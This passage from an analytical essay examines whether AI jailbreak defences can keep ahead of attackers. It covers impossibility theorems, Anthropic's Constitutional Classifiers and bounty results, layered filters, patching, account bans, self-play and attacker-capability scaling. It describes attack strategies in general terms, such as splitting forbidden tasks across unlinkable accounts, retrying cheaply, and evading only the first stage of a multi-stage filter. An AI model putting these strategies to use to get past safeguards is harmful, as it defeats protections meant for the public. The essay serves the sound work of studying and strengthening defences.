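Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that holds for outputs of limited length. A coded message means the same as the original to anyone who can decode it. If a filter checks only the output, and the user might know any code, then any text could be a harmful message in code, so the filter must pass everything or nothing. The argument requires a model that can apply any code the user describes, and they accept that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that also checks the request. A developer could also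 block replies that the filter can't interpret, though this would block some harmless ones.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) emphasises that safety is a claim about every possible input. A failed search therefore gives only a lower bound on C. To announce closure with certainty, a company would need a proof about its own system.

### How harmless parts can make a harmful whole

A user can divide a forbidden task into permitted questions, ask a chatbot each one in a separate conversation and combine the answers. A filter that examines one conversation at a time won't catch this, because each conversation contains only permitted questions. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Isaac Asimov story in which robots that may not harm humans take part in a poisoning. Several robots each carry out a step that looks innocent, and none of them knows the plan.

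This decomposition argument doesn't depend on undecidability. Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let the parts through, because each part is harmless on its own and ordinary users want it too. Attackers could therefore still get help from a model with a perfect score on a jailbreak test.

But the attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues point to the extreme case in which the parts are single letters. Any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who can ask for them in the right order already knows the text. Decomposition helps the attacker more when they learn more from the parts.

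Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this learning. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the conversations, and q is the confidence afterwards, the leak is

q × ln(q/p).

Going from 10% to 90% gives a leak of about 2.0. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold rise but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still knows very little. A developer could limit the expected leak by withholding some answers at random, and more often when an answer might reveal more. Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that any defence which guarantees such a limit also loses some usefulness, because the facts that help the attacker also help everyone else.

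The company could remember what each user has asked and stop answering when the pieces begin to fit together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines when this can work. If all of an attacker's requests can be traced to one person, a good enough monitor can block the last piece. But attackers may spread their requests over accounts that the company can't connect, and combine the answers on their own computers.

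Sun and colleagues give the defender every advantage except knowledge of who shares answers with whom. Their ideal defender sees the whole history of requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer contributes to each forbidden task. If attackers get one try per piece and their accounts look just like those of harmless users, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

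1 − B/D,

where B is the number of harmless requests for the same pieces that the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Halving the success rate therefore means paying half the full price in over-refusal.

In a simulation with 91 programming tasks, the defence mistakenly blocked 17.5% of the harmless requests for those pieces. If one in a hundred of all requests to the service were of this kind, fewer than 0.2% of all requests would be blocked by mistake, which a company might accept. The 17.5% fell to about 0.8% when harmless users had stable accounts that the defender could recognise.

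Retries remove most of this advantage. In the favourable simulation with recognisable accounts, the attack success rate rose from about zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The theorem behind these figures is that, for any fixed low rate of false blocks, the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows. The defender learns little from the retries, because a blocked attacker looks the same as a blocked programmer.

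Unlike most impossibility results, this one connects directly to C. Suppose a task has four pieces, each request gets through 20% of the time, and every try requires a new account. The attacker needs an average of five tries per piece, or 20 accounts in total. At $1 per account, the attack costs $20. If identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $500, it costs $10,000. Many people could no longer afford the attack, even though the company's filter is no better at recognising harm.

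Sun and colleagues list reliable identity checks, payment and limits on use among the possible remedies, all of which make access harder for honest users. A company can also refuse to give anyone one essential piece. That works no matter how many accounts or retries someone uses, but it also denies the piece to people who need it for something harmless.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

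Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a company has to run them on every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make it impossible for a classifier to catch every jailbreak.

Their main theorem covers filters that read only the prompt. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic locks that are quick to close but take a set amount of computation to open. Under this assumption, there is a model and a supply of harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The filter fails because only the model has enough time to open the lock.

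The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model in their proof is contrived. Their stronger versions of the theorem defeat any filter fast enough to be practical, but they require the model to work with the attacker, using a secret key. An ordinary commercial model is unlikely to do this unless someone has tampered with it.

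Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real. Programmers considered a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain only theoretical, but in 2016 a thief used it to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to check whether leading models have similar weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that they do or that finding one would be easy.

A developer can also avoid the theorem's assumptions, for example by using a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues think this makes little sense, because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. Their argument is convincing if the danger is the model itself. But in a jailbreak the danger is the user, and a company could reasonably run a second copy of its own model to check requests. This might double what the company spends on computation, which is expensive but feasible.

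Another way, which takes less compute, is to read the model's internal signals. The theorem covers filters that have no access to the model's internals, but a company can inspect its own model. A small probe could use the work the large model has already done to understand the prompt.

The filter can also read the answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about the limits of output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client. In the proof they choose the definition of harm as well as the model, so the result doesn't show that a filter must miss a recipe for a nerve agent. They say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

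Another answer to these results is to stop relying on inspection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that combines the probabilities several models assign to a possible output, and proves guarantees for the method. The idea comes from computer networks that keep working when some of their machines fail. It should help most if the models have different weaknesses, because their agreement would provide little protection against a jailbreak that works on all of them.

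### Can a system refuse perfectly and stay just as useful?

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no such rewriter can at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every result safe. Their title refers to prompt injection, but the proofs use only a score for how unsafe each prompt is, so they cover jailbreaks too. The computer program Lean has checked the proofs.

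Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1 and is safe if the score is below 0.5. The rewriter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If its output doesn't jump suddenly as the prompt changes, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe. With further assumptions about how steeply danger rises past this point, Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region beyond the boundary stays unsafe after rewriting.

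The theorem doesn't apply to most deployed classifiers, because they switch abruptly from passing to refusing at their threshold. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems, along with safety training and output filters. A safety margin like the one on Claude Fable 5 also avoids the theorem's conclusion. If the rewriter may alter any prompt that scores above 0.4, the highest-scoring prompts it leaves alone are still well below 0.5. As a result, some harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.5 are altered too.

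*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) has a comparable theorem about the model's parameters. It assumes that the model's behaviour varies so smoothly that its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. No single setting of the parameters can then exactly match one ideal on harmful requests and a different ideal on harmless ones. But the theorem rules out only an exact match. Very smooth functions can come extremely close to two different targets in two separate regions, and a developer needs only to come close enough.

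Some theorems favour the defender. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of the family of defences that disturb the prompt to break attacks that depend on its precise form. It reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks. Like an impossibility theorem, such a guarantee depends on its assumptions, so an attacker will look for a method that violates them.

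### Which outcomes the theorems exclude

The table shows what each result excludes if its assumptions hold.

| Result | What it excludes | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Closure through training that makes a behaviour rare but leaves it in the model | Separate classifiers, or a model without the dangerous knowledge |
| Glukhov and colleagues and Amer and colleagues, on undecidable policies | Closure through an output filter that never blocks anything harmless | Some over-refusal, limited outputs, or control of actions |
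| Sun and colleagues | Closure, and also a high plateau, for tasks that attackers can split up, while accounts and retries are cheap and false blocks rare | Identity checks, costly retries, or refusing an essential piece to everyone |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompt filters | Closure through a fast, external prompt filter, for some specially built models | A stronger filter, internal signals, or reading the answer |
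| Bhatt and colleagues | Closure through smooth rewriting that leaves all safe prompts unchanged | Outright refusal, or a safety margin |
| *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* | Closure through parameters that meet both ideals exactly | Behaviour that is close enough to both |

Nearly every row covers one kind of defence used alone. A company that combines training, classifiers, account checks and some over-refusal doesn't fully satisfy the assumptions of any single theorem. Nobody has proved either that such a combination must fail or that it can succeed completely.

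The results also differ in the kind of break they guarantee. A prompt that makes the whole model behave like its bad source would come close to a universal jailbreak. An undecidability theorem guarantees only that a filter misclassifies some outputs. Those outputs could have nothing in common, and if so, finding one would not give an attacker a reusable method.

Even where a theorem guarantees a universal jailbreak, finding one may be impossible in practice. If one exists among finitely many prompts, a blind search would eventually find it, so C must be finite. But C could still be larger than all the money in the world. People would then stop finding jailbreaks however hard they looked, and the history of C would look exactly as it would under closure.

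The theorems allow a low plateau or cycling but don't make either inevitable. C will fall again after a new defence only if the next jailbreak is easier to find than the last one, and a proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show that. The theorem on split-up tasks comes closest to addressing C. It implies that better recognition of harmful requests can't by itself keep C high if an attacker can always open another account and try again.

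## What lets defenders gain ground, and how do attackers reply?

The theorems allow C to rise a long way, and developers have several ways of trying to raise it. Attackers can counter most of them, but some countermeasures take far more resources than others. Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case, because the company has tested and described several versions since 2025.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

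*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these safeguards. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes many requests and replies for each category. Software translates and rephrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

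Anthropic first tested an expensive prototype by inviting 405 people to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. A real attacker could have used that bug just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

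The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a new version that also used less computation. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts and reported that 86% worked on the model alone and 4.4% worked with the classifiers on. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

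In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of this system for a week, in a challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that is about $555,000 of labour for one universal jailbreak. With only one success, the average time per universal jailbreak is very uncertain, and the 90% interval runs from about 800 to 72,000 hours.

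Anthropic notes two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether the answers they obtained were detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix the weaknesses they found.

### The second generation

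Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that the first design handled badly. One split up the harmful request, and the other disguised the answer. Both worked because neither classifier checked the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a replacement that checks both together.

Two successful attacks of these kinds reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A safeguard can therefore help even when it fails, if it forces attackers to use methods that make the model less competent. However, the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce competence less.

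Anthropic tested four designs with bounty hunters. In the table, a break is serious if one attack got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty hunters | Real-world requests refused | Cost of computation, first design = 100 |
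|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe first, probe and classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design, from January 2026, uses a probe that reads signals the main model has already computed, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version without finding a universal jailbreak.

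Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. But when the company rebuilt the first design for comparison, that version refused only 0.073% of requests, and the drop from there is about a third. Refusals and costs still both fell, with no sign that the system had become easier to break. A developer can't improve the trade-off between usefulness and security in this way just by making a classifier stricter.

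The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would still have had about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious break. Anthropic had also changed the prizes and half the questions by then. Bounty hunters can also miss universal jailbreaks. They found none in the third design, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

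The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. It recommended that companies monitor patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

### When do layers multiply?

Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which together block more when their holes don't line up. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and by the formula C = c/p the second layer makes a break ten times as expensive. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through and the cost of a break doesn't change.

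Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each layer misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The table applies this to a pair of mediocre layers and a pair of good ones.

| Correlation r | Past both, if each misses 10% | Gain in C from the second layer | Past both, if each misses 1% | Gain in C from the second layer |
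|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 times | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 times | 0.11% | 9.2 times |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 2.7 times | 0.31% | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 times | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 1 | 10% | None | 1% | None |

A correlation of 0.1 between layers roughly halves the benefit of adding a second mediocre layer, but removes more than 90% of the benefit of adding a second good one. So as individual layers improve, developers gain more from making them different from each other.

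The best argument for combining a probe with a classifier comes from a test in which Anthropic's researchers ran several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. This is probably because the probe reads the main model's internal signals while the classifier reads the text. But the test used recorded attacks. Someone attacking the live system would look for attacks that both detectors miss, so the detectors' scores could be more correlated in live use than they were in the test.

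Attackers don't always have to evade every stage of a multi-stage defense. In Anthropic's final design, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so evading the probe is enough. The second stage is meant to reduce costs and false alarms. The design is still sensible because the probe can have a very low threshold for flagging. It sends the second classifier about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

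The multiplication also depends on the attacker having to beat all the layers at once. If each of two independent layers lets through one candidate in 100, an attacker needs about 10,000 trials to beat both together. An attacker who could work on each layer separately would need only about 200. Developers therefore have a good reason not to reveal which layer blocked a request.

### Fast patching

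Defenders can gain ground by patching quickly, because a jailbreak that stops working after a day is much less useful than one that lasts a year. When Anthropic trained the first classifiers, it gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks for the training data. A developer can do the same with a newly reported jailbreak, and so train against many variants after seeing only one.

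The repair of Claude Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how fast defenders can respond. The model was offline for 19 days, though the engineering alone may have taken much less time. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

Suppose attackers need f days on average to find a new jailbreak, and the company needs d days to learn of it and block it. If they keep taking turns, the model is vulnerable for a share

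d / (f + d)

of the time. With f = 30 and d = 3, that is 9%. With d = 19, it is 39%. The weak point is the time needed to learn of the jailbreak. Enthusiasts who post their discoveries keep d short, but a criminal who tells nobody could keep using a jailbreak for months, unless the company notices the misuse itself.

How much a patch raises C depends on how varied the remaining jailbreaks are. If 20 unrelated kinds of attack work equally often, blocking one raises C by about 5%. If a single kind accounts for 90% of the working attacks, blocking it raises C tenfold. Early patches could therefore raise C much more than later ones.

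Patches can also add to over-refusal. The new classifier on Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If each patch added 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate, 20 patches would add 0.2 points, four times the refusal rate of the January 2026 system.

Developers can recover some of the usefulness that safeguards take away. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests now go to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish the time or cost needed to break either version, so some of the gain in usefulness may have come from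 weaker security.

### More reasoning before the answer

Many leading models reason in writing before they answer, and they can use that reasoning to work out the real purpose of a strange request. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zaremba and colleagues in which attacks succeeded less often when the model spent more computation on reasoning. It also cites evidence that attackers succeed more often when they spend more computation on producing attacks. Because extra computation helps both sides, the outcome depends largely on which side has to pay for more of it.

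A defender has to pay for its defense on every request, whereas an attacker's spending ends with the search for a jailbreak. If a company handles a billion requests a day and spends an extra tenth of a cent on reasoning for each, the bill is $1 million a day. If it uses a cheap probe to pick out the most suspicious 5.5% of requests and reserves the extra reasoning for those, the bill for that reasoning drops to $55,000 a day.

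Reasoning can't supply facts that the conversation doesn't contain. A security engineer and a criminal might send the same program and ask for its flaws in the same words. The model can't reliably tell them apart, however long it reasons, so the company needs other information about the user.

### Account bans and verified access

People who search for jailbreaks accumulate blocked requests. When Anthropic counted attempts in its bounty programme, it included only users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might be using the access for something else. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, one hundredth of that cutoff.

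Suppose a company suspends every account after its third blocked request. An account would last 60 requests on average if 5% of its requests were blocked, and 6,000 if 0.05% were. At the 5% rate, an attacker who needs 10,000 requests to find a jailbreak would use up about 167 accounts. These would add only $167 to C at $1 each, but about $83,000 at $500 each, which is more than most improvements to a classifier could add.

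Such a rule would work badly for some users, which the average doesn't show. A toxicologist might trigger the classifier every day and would be automatically banned long before a careful criminal. Attackers can also spread their requests across accounts that the company can't link, the problem Sun and colleagues analysed.

Verified access helps the toxicologist and also lets a company make its public safeguards stricter. If nine in ten of the harmless requests that look dangerous come from people who can prove what they do, then once those people have their own access, a strict public classifier wrongly blocks only a tenth as many of them. Anthropic aims to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's computers) and similar work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to known good users. It also runs a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive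 safeguards on some of its models.

A verified account is worth much more to an attacker than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser. C can't be higher than the cost of stealing or renting a verified account plus the cost of breaking those safeguards. If a company strengthens its public classifier a hundredfold, the weakest point may therefore become a verified researcher's reused password.

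### Removing the dangerous knowledge

Developers use classifiers and bans to try to stop people from extracting dangerous information from a model. They can also leave such information out of the training data, so that there is less to extract.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. When Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals of 22 open-weight models, no model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by more than four percentage points. They also say that attempts to make finished models unlearn hazardous abilities have been unsuccessful. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data from the start looks more promising.

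Removing documents from the training data should work best for rare facts. A developer could remove documents on a particular nerve agent without much effect on what the model knows about ordinary chemistry. Skills are harder to remove because harmful and legitimate uses can overlap, as they do in attacking and repairing software. A very capable model might also work out a missing fact from general principles, an attacker might supply the missing document, or a model with web access might find it. For closed models, data removal is a useful extra layer of defense, and its failures are probably quite different from a classifier's.

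### Training attacker and defender against each other

Human attackers are slow, so developers also train one model to attack another. In the fullest version, called self-play, both models learn from each round. The attacker earns a reward when it gets harmful help from the defender, and the defender earns one when it safely refuses. The defender must also lose reward for refusing harmless requests, or it will learn to refuse everything.

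Game theory describes where such training might end. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, X and Y, and a developer can train a model mainly against one of them. An attack succeeds 2% of the time against a model trained for it and 30% of the time against the other model. If the developer always uses the model trained against X, attackers will use Y and succeed 30% of the time. If it instead picks one of the two models at random for each request, both kinds of attack succeed 16% of the time:

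½ × 2% + ½ × 30% = 16%.

An attacker who also chooses at random can keep the developer from improving on the same 16%. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests has an equilibrium.

An equilibrium is useful because it limits how often even the best attacker in the game can succeed, while testing a model on old attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. But the limit could be high: at 16% per attempt, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The limit also covers only the attacks in the game, so a third kind, Z, might succeed every time.

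Training may also never reach the equilibrium. A defender that learns to stop attack X will push the attacker towards attack Y. If the defender then learns to stop Y but forgets X, the attacker can go back to X. This can repeat forever, producing the cycling outcome even though a stable solution exists. Keeping old attacks in the training data helps, because the defender then has to handle X and Y together.

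The larger problem is that an attacker model that finds one productive trick may keep using it and stop exploring, so the defender learns to resist only a narrow range of attacks. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that safety training Qwen3-4B against attacks in ordinary language left it easier to break with a different kind of search. OpenAI ran 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6, but British testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

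More computation may not help defenders gain ground. Panfilov and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues, who studied how adversarial training scales with computation and concluded that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders do.

### What happens when the attacker is a better model?

As AI takes over more of the attacking, researchers can measure the attacker's ability. Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. They used 50 harmful requests and four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and scored each pair by its most successful method.

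More capable attackers broke more targets, and more capable targets were harder to break. What best predicted success was the gap between the two. If a is the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro and t is the target's, the gap is

g = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)].

The logarithms stretch the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The median curve for the share s of requests that the attacker breaks is then

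ln[s/(1 − s)] = 1.73g − 0.79.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap g | Predicted share broken within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +0.98 | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | −0.81 | 10% |
| 80% | 95% | −1.56 | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 31% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume a human expert would score 89.8%. Their curve predicts that this expert would succeed on 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, and on 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

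But an attacker who uses AI improves too. When attacker and target are equally capable, the curve predicts that attacks will succeed on 31% of requests, whether both models score 80% or both score 95%. If the curve holds for the leading models, general progress in AI won't end the contest, because it strengthens both sides equally. The success rate depends on how far the attacker's model lags behind the target. For example, an attacker whose model scores 86% would succeed on 19% of requests against a target that scores 90%.

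That lag may favour defenders. Leading models usually refuse to help with attacks, so a criminal has to jailbreak one first or use an open-weight model, and the best of those are some months behind. A company can attack its own product with an unrestricted model of the same strength, or with a stronger one that it hasn't released. On this curve, a criminal whose model scores 80% succeeds on 10% of requests against a target that scores 90%, while the company's own red team succeeds on 31%. The company should therefore be able to find and fix many of the weaknesses first, if it makes the effort.

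The prediction for leading models is an extrapolation, because the study didn't test them against each other. The strongest attacker scored about 62%, and every closed reasoning model among the targets scored higher than any attacker. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide near the top of the scale. If a 95% attacker faces a 97% target, predicted success falls from 31% to 15%, but errors in the test could produce a two-point gap.

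The curve also covers single harmful answers, not universal jailbreaks. But it gives little reassurance about severe harms, because attackers did better on a separate set of requests about catastrophic risks than on the main set.

Safety work can make a model much harder to jailbreak than its capability scores predict. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the median because they were such outliers. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and the smaller Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Without these models, capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were, compared with just under 10% in the UK AI Security Institute's analysis (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to very strong and gave them all the same safety instructions, while the Institute compared leading models, which differ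 less in ability. For a forecast about leading models, the Institute's comparison is probably the better guide to how much capability alone protects a target.

### Why static tests overstate robustness

A static test measures average success over a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers soon concentrate on whatever works best.

Suppose a test covers ten styles of attack in equal numbers. A classifier stops 99% of attacks in nine of the styles but only 60% in the tenth. The static success rate is 4.9%:

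(9 × 1% + 40%) / 10 = 4.9%.

An attacker who notices the weak style will succeed 40% of the time, about eight times as often. Someone who then improves on that style will succeed even more often, although the test result hasn't changed.

The first Constitutional Classifiers let through only 4.4% of attacks in a test of 10,000 fixed prompts, yet the public found a universal jailbreak within a week. The fixed prompts included attacks designed to get around classifiers, but members of the public could also look at a refusal and try something else.

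In the capability-gap study, stronger attack methods broke targets that weaker methods couldn't, even with the same attacking model. Attack models trained against one target also tend to do poorly against newer targets. A developer who tests a new model with last year's attack software may therefore see attack success fall steeply, more because the software is old than because the safeguards are better.

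Adaptive tests are better than static ones, although a failed search gives only a lower bound on C. They can also exaggerate the danger, as when a grader gives attackers feedback that a criminal wouldn't have. Static tests are still useful after an update, when a developer can rerun thousands of old attacks overnight to check whether any work again.

### New features reopen old problems

Safeguards protect a particular product, and companies keep changing their products. For example, a classifier trained on text may miss a harmful request when it appears in an image. The developer then has to collect new training data and repeat much of the red-teaming, while attackers can start with ideas that used to work on text.

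Attackers also began to exploit long prompts once models could read them. Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which one such attack kept getting more successful as the attacker added material. A classifier has to read everything the model reads, so long inputs take a lot of computation to check and test. When Anthropic's researchers compared their probes and classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, although leading models accept far more.

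Tools turn a harmful answer into a harmful action. Panfilov and colleagues mention a robot dog, controlled by a language model, that researchers jailbroke into causing harm in the physical world. Tools also make false alarms more costly. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of exchanges. In a chat, that is one interruption in 2,000 replies. An agent that takes 200 steps to finish a job would, if the errors are independent, be interrupted in

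1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of its harmless jobs. To get back to one job in 2,000, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate per step about 200-fold. Without a much better classifier, that means a looser threshold, and C falls even though attackers have learned nothing new.

Long-term memory can help either side. Attackers can more easily split a harmful task over weeks of conversations, but the company also gets a longer record to check, if it is willing to keep one and its users are willing to allow it.

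## How did similar contests in other fields turn out?

The jailbreak contest is only about four years old. People have attacked image classifiers for more than a decade, and operating systems and phones for even longer. Defenders have made progress in all three older contests, but none has ended. People stop writing about a contest once it is over, so these examples may make such endings look rarer than they are.

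### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. In 2013, researchers showed they could make a classifier give the wrong label, such as calling a cat a bird, by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others proposed defences, many of which soon failed.

The best-known demonstration is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Anish Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. Some defences disrupt this calculation without making the classifier more robust. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they can do so by including a step that has no usable gradient, adding randomness,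 or running so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong until somebody designs an attack for it. A language model that resists every published jailbreak may also be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

Researchers responded by agreeing on a harder common test, the RobustBench leaderboard. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. A standard package of several strong attacks searches for a change within that limit that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Because the package can miss weaknesses, the organisers also invite adaptive attacks on entries that look suspiciously good.

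Robust accuracy rose slowly from 2019 to 2024, by just under three points a year. RobustBench lists a 2019 model at 59.5%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, gives 66.1% for a 2021 model and 71.1% for a 2023 model. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), so the record is at least that high. The best classifiers score close to 100% on unaltered images.

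Some of the gain came from larger networks. The three models on CodeSOTA's list have 70 layers, compared with 28 in the 2019 model. New ideas for defences often added little. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini copied leaderboard rows in which five entries published between 2019 and 2022 all score between 59.5% and 60.3%. Adjacent entries in a ranking are bound to have similar scores, but some of these defences from 2022 were hardly better than one from 2019.

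Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with larger networks and more and better training data. After showing people the altered images that had fooled their best model, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of these images no longer clearly showed the original object. The remaining ten-point gap is thus partly a fault in the benchmark, whose rule about pixel changes allows some that change what the picture shows.

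Even a classifier at the ceiling would offer little protection against an attacker who can choose the image. If attacks on different images succeed independently, an attacker who tries ten images has a 95% chance of at least one success against a classifier that withstands 74% of attacks, and a 65% chance against one that withstands 90%. Each attack needs only modest computation, so in the terms used for jailbreaks, this contest has so far stayed on a low plateau. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) still treated the problem as unsolved.

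### A forecast of robustness that was too optimistic

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Forecasters on Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The table compares their forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
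|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters underestimated progress on all three capability benchmarks and overestimated it on robustness, where the record hardly moved. The first model to pass 70.4% on CodeSOTA's list dates from 2023.

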